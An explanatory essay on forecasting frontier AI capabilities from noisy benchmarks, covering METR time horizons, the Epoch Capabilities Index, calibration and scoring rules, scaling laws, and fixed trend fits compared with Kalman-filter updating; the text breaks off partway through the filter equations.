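# Forecasting frontier AI capabilities from noisy benchmarks: updating with each result or fitting a trend once

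## What is being forecast, and what makes a forecast well calibrated?

Forecasting frontier AI capabilities means estimating, in probabilities, what the most capable AI models will be able to do at some later date. Most forecasts start from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Forecasters plot scores against release dates, fit a trend and extend it. They differ in how they handle the next result. Some keep the original curve, and some fit it again. Others use a method from engineering and economics that treats the trend itself as changing over time and corrects the estimate after every result. Comparing these approaches requires knowing what quantity is being forecast, how far ahead, and how to score a probability against an outcome.

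### From single scores to a frontier series

Developers release many models, most of them smaller or cheaper than the best, so a plot of every score is scattered. A frontier series records only the best score that any released model has reached so far. Forecasters build one by going through the models in order of release and keeping only those that beat every earlier model. If four successive models score 40%, 52%, 47% and 61%, the series is 40%, 52%, 61%, without the model at 47%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses this rule for the trendlines in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A frontier series never falls, but stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps.

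It also depends on which models have been measured. METR warns readers not to treat its live results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as a complete record of the most capable models. After the May 2026 update, the page still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Existing estimates can also change. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new values fell inside the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). Today's published series may therefore differ from the one a forecaster had a year ago, which matters for any test on past data.

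Benchmark percentages are hard to extrapolate. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, points out that bad and very bad models both score 0%, while good and excellent models both score 100%. Scores separate models only in the middle of the range, which models now pass through quickly. A straight line fitted to the percentages soon exceeds 100%, and a curve that flattens at 100% reflects the benchmark's ceiling rather than the models' capabilities. Forecasters have therefore moved to scales without such a ceiling, two of which dominate.

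### The time horizon

The time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from one second to about 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, $t$. Then they ran each AI model on the tasks several times and fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

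$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each model. When a task's length $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two horizons imply a $\beta$ of roughly 0.7 per doubling of task length, which gives a predicted success rate of about one in three on a two-hour task and one in five on a four-hour task.

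Kwa and colleagues then regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date and found a doubling every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The exponential shape is a finding because, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, release dates are not used to estimate the horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as the time a model can work unattended. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

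Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that improves at a steady pace would move through that range quickly, and the horizon series would show a burst of progress caused by the measurement scale. Individual horizons are also noisier than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation tested, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

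### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does without human times and combines many benchmarks instead. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and its core is a curve of the same family:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise. None of these is known in advance, so the fit estimates them all together, making the predicted scores as close as possible to the 1,324 actual scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This is possible because different benchmarks share some models. If an old model and a middling one were both scored on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one were both scored on a hard benchmark, the middling model links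 the other two, although they have no benchmark in common. Chess ratings link players who have never met in much the same way.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. A model one unit above WinoGrande's difficulty then has a predicted score of 73% on it, and a model three units above has 95%. Capability can keep rising long after scores on WinoGrande have levelled off. On this scale the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI's published index uses a different unit. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee's breakdown also shows that a single number can hide differences between subjects. On software benchmarks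 alone, Fable leads Astra by 167 to 164.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability score with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Nguyen and Fithian describe a tradeoff between the measures, in which the ECI gives up the link to an outside unit such as hours so that it can combine many benchmarks. Forecasters also need to remember that new results can shift the ECI scores of old models, because the fit estimates everything jointly.

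### Three targets

"Where will AI be?" can mean at least three things, and they differ in how soon anyone learns the answer.

The nearest target is the next benchmark result, which is the horizon or ECI score of the next model measured. It resolves within weeks or months, so a forecaster who makes these predictions repeatedly builds a track record. The question still needs careful wording, because the next model's score may not be a new record, and only a record changes the frontier series.

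A forecast can also look further ahead, to the level of the trend in a year. On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The longest measured by then was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 by year-end. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. That is at about the 99th percentile of her January forecast, if we treat it as a normal distribution over doublings. She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure this. In May METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and in November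 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. So a year-ahead forecast may be hard to score even after the year is over.

The most distant target is the date of a milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. If Lifland's distribution is right, there is a 10% chance that his forecast can't be scored before 2070. The dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate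 slowdown would leave the forecasts unresolved.

A good record on the next result is weak evidence of accuracy over the year ahead, and weaker evidence of accuracy about the milestone, partly because a forecaster with the wrong slope can look excellent for months. Kwa and colleagues gave an interval of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time. The predicted horizons at the two ends of that interval differ by about 4% after one month, which is far too little to notice in noisy data, but by a factor of four after three years.

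Forecasting a milestone adds another kind of error, because someone must decide which point on the trend counts as reaching it. Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his requirement for the 80% time horizon from three years to one. If his estimated doubling time of four months is held constant, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months, and no benchmark result could have shown whether the new requirement was right.

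Forecasters can test a long-range model on quantities it predicts along the way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did this with their own model in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based distribution had given a probability of under 4% that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by that month. They interpreted METR's latest estimate for Anthropic as implying such a speed-up. One surprise of that size is a good reason to look for a fault in the model, though it does not refute it.

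### Calibration, sharpness and scores

A probabilistic forecast is a distribution over possible outcomes, with cumulative distribution function $F$ and density $f$. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For numerical quantities, full calibration means that the percentiles $F(y)$, where $y$ is the observed value, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts.

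Interval coverage is the version most people check. If forecast $i$ comes with a 90% interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the coverage over $n$ forecasts is the share of outcomes that fall inside:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,\}$$

The share of outcomes that fall inside a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals should be near 0.9, but over a short record it can differ noticeably by chance. With 20 independent forecasts, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's intervals will contain 16 or fewer of the outcomes about 13% of the time. If an overconfident forecaster's 90% intervals really contain only 80% of outcomes, they will still contain 17 or more of the 20 about 41% of the time. Year-ahead forecasts made a month apart share most of their errors, so 20 of them carry much less information than 20 independent ones.

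Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster who gives an absurdly wide interval nine times and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time gets 90% coverage without providing useful information. Forecasts therefore also need to be judged on sharpness, which is how concentrated they are, measured for instance by the width of the interval. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, not on the outcome. The aim is to make the forecast as sharp as possible while keeping it calibrated.

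Scoring rules put both qualities into one number. The logarithmic score is

$$\text{LogS}(f,y) = -\ln f(y)$$

and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

Lower values are better for both the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The log score depends only on the forecast density at the value that occurred. The CRPS measures the gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step function at the outcome, in the units of the quantity being forecast. If the forecast is a single number rather than a distribution, the CRPS equals the absolute error. Both scores are proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scores to choose between competing success curves, and the same scores work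 for forecasts over time.

Suppose two forecasters predict a time horizon, both with a median of 16 hours and a bell curve over doublings. The standard deviation is a quarter of a doubling for the narrow forecast and one doubling for the wide one. The horizon turns out to be 32 hours. The last two columns give the scores if the horizon had been exactly 16 hours.

| Forecast | 90% interval | LogS at 32 h | CRPS at 32 h | LogS at 16 h | CRPS at 16 h |
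|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 12 to 21 h | 7.53 | 0.86 | −0.47 | 0.06 |
| Wide | 5 to 50 h | 1.42 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.23 |

When the outcome is 32 hours, only the wide forecast's interval contains it. Both scores favour the wide forecast, but by very different margins. Its density at 32 hours is about 450 times as high, and the gap between the two log scores depends directly on that ratio. The narrow forecaster needs between four and five direct hits to make up for this miss on the log score, but only one and a half on the CRPS. The choice of score can therefore change how methods rank, and a method that wins on the CRPS but loses on the log score probably makes forecasts that are usually close but occasionally far too confident.

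### The four competitors

Let $y$ be either the logarithm of the time horizon or the ECI score, and let the straight line $y = a + bt$ describe its trend over time $t$. We compare four methods for forecasting $y$.

- A frozen fit estimates $a$ and $b$ once, from the data up to some date, and keeps them.
- A refit on all data estimates the same line again after each new result. The estimate of $b$ moves, but the method still assumes that one slope holds for the whole record.
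- A refit on a recent window uses only, say, the last two years, and so adapts to a new slope by forgetting the old one.
- A filter keeps all the data and assumes that the level and the slope themselves drift by small random amounts between results. The Kalman filter is the standard example.

The choice of which period to fit has a large effect on the forecast. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the time horizon doubled every 212 days over the whole record and every 104 days for 2024 models alone. Starting from 59 minutes, the horizon one year later would be a little over three hours at the first rate and about eleven hours at the second. Kwa and colleagues thought the early fits to short windows were too unstable to extrapolate.

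A fair comparison requires every method to forecast the same later date from the same starting date, using only information public on that starting date. A curve frozen in March 2025 will probably forecast December 2026 less accurately than a filter last updated in November 2026, but the filter has 20 more months of results and looks only one month ahead. The frozen curve and a curve refitted to all the data are identical on the day of the first fit and diverge only as new results arrive, so the difference between their later scores measures the value of the new data. When the refitted curve and the filter forecast from the same date over the same distance, the difference between their scores measures the value of letting the trend change. A program can compute an estimate from scratch or by adjusting the previous one, but that choice is a separate matter of arithmetic.

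## How does a curve fitted once become a forecast?

A forecaster can use a curve fitted once to predict a date in two ways. The simpler way is to draw a straight line through benchmark scores and release dates and extend it until it crosses a threshold. The other is to start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, and use it to estimate the model's loss, then its benchmark score, and then the date. This partly explains why scores rise, but it requires estimating more quantities.

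### From compute to loss

Developers begin a language model with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. When developers keep the training method the same and add compute $C$, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve:

$$L(C) = E + \frac{A}{C^{a}}$$

$E$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Developers estimate all three constants from small models, then use them to predict the loss of a large one. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls predictably as compute grows over many orders of magnitude. Researchers soon found similar laws in other domains, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) recounts.

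The curve relating loss to compute is derived from one with two inputs, model size and training data. A model with $p$ parameters trained on $d$ units of text has a loss of roughly $E + P/p^{u} + Q/d^{v}$, and its compute is proportional to $pd$. For a given amount of compute, loss is lowest when the two shrinking terms are in a constant ratio. Substituting that ratio back gives the compute curve's exponent, $a = uv/(u+v)$. If $u$ and $v$ are both 0.3, $a$ is 0.15, and ten times the compute removes 29% of the loss above the floor $E$.

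A forecaster needs the law in reverse, to find the compute that reaches a given loss:

$$C = \left(\frac{A}{L-E}\right)^{1/a}$$

With $a = 0.15$ the exponent $1/a$ is 6.7, so small errors in loss become large errors in compute. If the target requires 10% less loss above the floor than the forecaster thought, the compute requirement doubles. Such errors are easy to make. A curve with a slightly higher floor and a slightly steeper exponent can fit the small models almost as well and give a different prediction for the large one. Badly tuned small models also distort the curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that the promised predictability at large scale proved difficult to achieve. But it found that with rigorous tuning the laws hold even for models of a few million parameters, though extrapolating from them still takes care.

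### From loss to a benchmark score

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for loss itself as a shared measure of progress between developers. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and perplexity is another way of expressing loss. Most forecasts concern what models can do, however, so they need a second curve from loss to score. The usual choice is a sigmoid:

$$S(L) = g + (1-g)\,\sigma\big(m\,(L_0 - L)\big)$$

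Here $g$ is the score from guessing, $L_0$ is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and $m$ is the steepness. Small models tend to be on the flat lower part of this curve, where they score about as well as guessing, so their results contain almost no information about $L_0$ or $m$. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says one reason such capabilities are hard to predict is that performance looks the same at every small scale.

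*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on the second step and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear law, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could change the trend completely. The 39% measures how often one family of laws fits closely, not how often forecasts succeed. Some other curve might fit the remaining cases, but the forecaster has to pick it before the large model exists.

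Other researchers predict the benchmark score directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that this often works well under controlled conditions, although scaling laws for task performance are substantially noisier than those for loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far such a law can extrapolate by fitting it to benchmark pass rates from models trained with less compute, then measuring the relative error of its prediction for the model trained with the most. The forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. Without them, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

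Two orders of magnitude is a comfortable range for a company planning its next training run. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, though, a forecaster uses it up in a little over three years, and that assumes everyone keeps training models in the same way. Companies do not. After pretraining they apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, and this stage can raise benchmark scores without any change in pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The Japanese news site oaoage summarised the comparison in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

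| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so any curve from loss to score must give them the same score, but their actual scores are 15.5 points apart. The curve must also put GPT-4.5 above o3, although GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. The mismatch is smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

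### From compute to a date

The last step is to project how fast training compute will grow. An example with invented numbers shows how errors at each step change the forecast. Suppose the newest model's loss is 0.5 above the floor, the benchmark threshold requires 0.4, $a$ is 0.15 and compute grows fourfold a year. Reaching the threshold then requires $(0.5/0.4)^{6.7}$, or about 4.4, times the present compute, which will take 13 months. If the sigmoid was slightly off and the threshold requires 0.36, the wait is 19 months. If the sigmoid was right but compute grows only threefold a year, the wait is 16 months.

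The starting point is also uncertain, because companies seldom publish the training compute of closed models and forecasters rely on outside estimates. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under $10^{26}$ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. A reply to that post adds that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

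Compute estimates that are too high by a constant factor do little harm, since the same error appears in the fit and in the projection and cancels. But if the overestimates have grown over time, compute seems to have risen faster than it did, and a forecaster will credit it with gains that came from better training methods.

### Better algorithms as a missing input

Those better methods are the largest thing a fixed compute law leaves out. Ho and colleagues estimated their effect by relating the capability score $C_m$ of a model to its training compute $F_m$:

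$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

The constant $k$ is the gain from more compute with the algorithms held fixed, and $b$ represents the quality of the algorithms. Estimating $k$ required models that shared a recipe but differed in compute. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, gave an average $k$ of 0.168. At the frontier, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of $\exp(0.297/0.168)$, or about six.

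A law without this term underestimates effective compute, the amount that the old algorithms would have needed, by a further factor of six (0.78 orders of magnitude) each year, so after two years it is off by a factor of 36. On the capability scale, the omission lowers the forecast by 0.3 units a year. The whole frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so a forecast from compute alone would have captured less than half of the rise. In the invented example above, combining sixfold efficiency gains with fourfold compute growth shortens the wait from 13 months to under six.

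The obvious fix is to replace $C$ with $C \cdot 6^{t}$, where $t is the number of years since the fit, but the six is a rough estimate. The two older LLaMA generations gave fivefold and fourfold gains a year and LLaMA 3.1 gave twentyfold, while the full range ran from no gain to a factor of 50 (0 to 1.7 orders of magnitude a year). Ho and colleagues also had to assume that an improvement helps equally at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why this is doubtful, using a hypothetical technique that might save 10% of compute at $10^{20}$ operations and make training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If gains vary with scale like this, the yearly multiplier depends on how fast compute grows.

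Judging by OpenAI's data, a forecaster would not avoid these problems by plotting loss against release date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two line segments to the losses that OpenAI published for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it. Extending a line fitted at the end of 2025 would have given a drop of less than 0.02 between February and November 2026, compared with about 0.12 on the steeper segment.

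The new slope may not be any safer to extrapolate. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

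### A line in release date

The shorter route drops compute, loss and algorithms and uses only the dates. Let $y_0$ be the level of the trend at time $t_0$, $b$ its slope per year and $y^*$ the threshold. (This $b$ is the slope of the trend in time, as in the line $y = a + bt$, and no longer the quality of the algorithms.) The forecast date is

$$t^* = t_0 + \frac{y^* - y_0}{b}$$

An error in the level shifts the date by that error divided by the slope. An error in the slope matters more the further away the threshold is. If the level has standard error $s_0$, the slope has standard error $s_b$, the two errors are independent and the wait is $T = t^* - t_0$, then approximately

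$$\text{sd}(t^*) = \frac{\sqrt{s_0^2 + T^2 s_b^2}}{b}$$

Ho and colleagues made a forecast of this kind, which they call naive, from their capability index. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so they expected it to rise another 1.65 units in the three years to October 2028, reaching a score of about 4.4. GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the expected rise is roughly three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

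The 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.45 to 0.67, so the score would reach 4.4 between spring 2028 and summer 2029 if the slope were the only source of error. The interval extends further on the late side because the slope is in the denominator. A standard error of 0.1 units in the starting level, which is a guess, would widen the interval to about eight months either way. With these figures, the starting level contributes more error than the slope for thresholds less than 21 months away, and less for more distant ones.

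Converting the score into a time horizon adds one more fitted curve. Ho and colleagues used $h = \exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$, with $h$ in minutes, and reported a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30. Because the formula is exponential, an increase of 0.1 in the capability score lengthens the horizon by 45%. A score of exactly 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, or 11 weeks of round-the-clock time, so the published 17 weeks appear to be calendar weeks, equivalent to about 70 working weeks of 40 hours.

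Ho and colleagues also tested the method as of September 2024. Its forecast for the following year would have been slightly too low, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just then. When they let the line bend once, it fit best with the bend in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The later slope lies outside the 95% interval for the single line's slope. If it persisted, models would reach the score of 4.4 about seven months earlier than in the central forecast.

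### Uncertainty about the shape of the curve

How can a 95% interval exclude the slope that a slightly different fit prefers? The interval answers a narrow question: given that the trend is a straight line, which slopes are compatible with the data? It contains no allowance for the trend being something else. A full forecast would average over the candidate shapes $M$:

$$p(t^* \mid \text{data}) = \sum_M p(M \mid \text{data})\; p(t^* \mid M, \text{data})$$

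Reporting the interval from one curve assumes that curve is correct with probability 1. The data on time horizons don't justify this, because they don't rule out other curves.

The clearest demonstration is *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results. It treats the tasks like exam questions that differ in difficulty even when they take people equally long, estimates every model's ability jointly with the difficulties, and lets ability follow one of four shapes over time. A linear path in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. A quadratic path accelerates, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating path levels off. All four fit about equally well, both in how they predict results left out of the fit and in the accuracy of their probabilities. They give very different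 dates, shown here as 95% credible intervals for the 50% horizon:

| Shape of trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | March 2028 – May 2029 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 – October 2028 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | May 2027 – January 2029 | December 2028 – January 2033 |

The saturating trend almost never reaches either threshold. Giving equal weight to the linear and quadratic trends produces an interval of nearly five years for the 125-year horizon, from the second half of 2028 to the middle of 2033. The linear trend alone produces an interval of 28 months. The author says both intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exactly known.

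A commenter from METR objected that the results go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the shapes would fit the early years badly. The author then refitted all four to the whole record. The differences in fit became, if anything, smaller, though every smooth curve fit poorly around a visible kink in mid-2024. The choice between shapes therefore rests mostly on prior belief, which may be well founded. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year but expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. That forecast rests on a causal argument that could not have come from any of the four curves.

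The reanalysis also shows how a disagreement over definitions can lead to an error in the curve's level. An 80% horizon can be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or a random task of that length. The second figure is lower because some random tasks are hard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two definitions gave 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, a gap of 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, that gap should shift the forecast date for any threshold by 20 months. In the linear model, the date for a one-month horizon at 80% success did move from February 2029 to October 2030. METR staff replied that their own method is closer to the random-task definition, and the author withdrew the claim that it measured the average-difficulty one. A statistician who works with METR had also built a similar model and got 80% horizons about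 twice as long as METR's.

### Sigmoids with a date attached

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They fitted the horizon itself rather than its logarithm. The estimated inflection point, after which yearly gains shrink, was 6 June 2025, about eight months before they published. METR had earlier placed any such point far in the future.

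The sigmoid fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair, because METR's fit minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while theirs minimises errors in the horizon itself, where the few longest values dominate. Both figures also come from the data used to fit the curves.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after this forecast's inflection date, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the forecast's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. The simple sigmoid was already wrong by the month it appeared. The record in mid-January 2026 was about five hours, and METR estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, with the lower end of the interval at 5.3 hours.

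Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting because it includes a mechanism. It treats the horizon as the product of two parts, one for the base model and one for reasoning, each following its own sigmoid in release date. They prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, slows each time one of them levels off, and flattens after the last one does. Someone who watched only the total could mistake a series of separate breakthroughs for a single steady exponential. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the base part and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

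Ge and colleagues' account of past progress holds up fairly well, at least for OpenAI. Mowshowitz observes that the company's pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all its progress in that period came from later stages of training. Their extrapolation has done worse. Pretraining began to improve quickly again in the same month they published, which would not happen if the base component were past its inflection point. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared candidate curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models.

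Whether reasoning passed an inflection point in June is harder to test, because METR had said in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. But in November Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau from mid-2026. Ge and colleagues had presented their curves as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They were right about the fragility, though the trend broke upwards.

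### The case for a fixed fit

A curve fitted once can be wrong in many ways, but part of its appeal is that it works well in the setting it came from. A developer who keeps the training recipe constant and trains a model ten times larger than the last has good reason to trust a fitted curve.

For public forecasts, the main advantage of a fixed curve is transparency. A reader who has the data, the formula and the starting date can reproduce the forecast with a few lines of code and see which assumption produced the result. A fixed curve is also hard to adjust after the fact. Ge and colleagues published dates, and a single later measurement showed that the simpler of their two curves had failed. If they had refitted the sigmoid after every release, its ceiling would have risen with each new model, and the inflection point could have stayed close to the present indefinitely.

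Fitting a trend once only works if the forecaster also fixes everything else that could change the forecast, so the threshold, the version of the data and the interval all need to be recorded with the curve. A capability score of 4.4 is hard to interpret without the set of benchmarks that defines the scale, and METR has re-estimated old time horizons on new tasks.

Noise in later results also doesn't affect a fixed curve, because the curve isn't updated with them. Suppose a forecaster had instead restarted the trend from METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. Every later forecast date would be five months too early if the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, and almost eleven months too late if it was 66 hours, the top.

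A frozen curve also misses real changes in the trend, and the resulting error grows over time, unlike the noise in a single result. In Ho and colleagues' data, the slope is 0.55 units a year for the single line and 0.689 after the bend. If the steeper slope is correct and a typical score is off by 0.1 units, the frozen line's error is as large as the noise in one measurement after about nine months, and twice as large after a year and a half.

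## How does a predict-and-update forecast work, and how does it differ from refitting?

A predict-and-update forecast starts with estimates of the trend's current level and slope. The forecaster uses them to predict the next benchmark result, then corrects both in proportion to the error once the result arrives. How much they change also depends on how uncertain the estimates were and how noisy the result is. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, gives the exact correction when the trend is linear and all the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, traces an extended version to the Apollo programme, whose guidance computer estimated a spacecraft's path from measured angles between celestial bodies.

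### A trend that can move

A straight line has one level at the start and one slope throughout. A state-space model lets both of them change between results. Let $\ell_i$ be the true level of the trend when result $i$ arrives, $b_i$ its slope and $\Delta_i$ the time since the previous result. Then

$$\ell_i = \ell_{i-1} + \Delta_i\, b_{i-1} + u_i, \qquad b_i = b_{i-1} + w_i, \qquad y_i = \ell_i + \varepsilon_i$$

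The score $y_i$ is the only observed quantity. The term $\varepsilon_i$, with variance $R$, is measurement noise, the gap between the score and the trend. The terms $u_i$ and $w_i$, with variances $Q_\ell$ and $Q_b$, are process noise, the random changes in the trend. If $Q_\ell$ and $Q_b$ are both zero, the trend is a straight line.

The forecaster's knowledge at a given moment consists of five numbers: the estimates $\hat\ell$ and $\hat b$, their variances $V_\ell$ and $V_b$, and their covariance $C$. The covariance is usually positive, because if the trend has been rising faster than the forecaster thought, its present level is probably higher too.

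The prediction step moves these numbers forward to the date of the next result. A minus sign marks a value from before that result arrives:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell^- &= \hat\ell + \Delta\,\hat b, \qquad b^- = \hat b \\
V_\ell^- &= V_\ell + 2\Delta\, C + \Delta^2 V_b + Q_\ell \\
C^- &= C + \Delta\, V_b + Q_{\ell b} \\
V_b^- &= V_b + Q_b
\end{aligned}$$

The estimate of the level rises along the slope, and its variance grows because an uncertain slope makes the future level uncertain. ($Q_{\ell b}$ is the covariance between the two kinds of process noise, and is often zero.) The forecast for the score itself is $\ell^-$, with variance

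$$S = V_\ell^- + R$$

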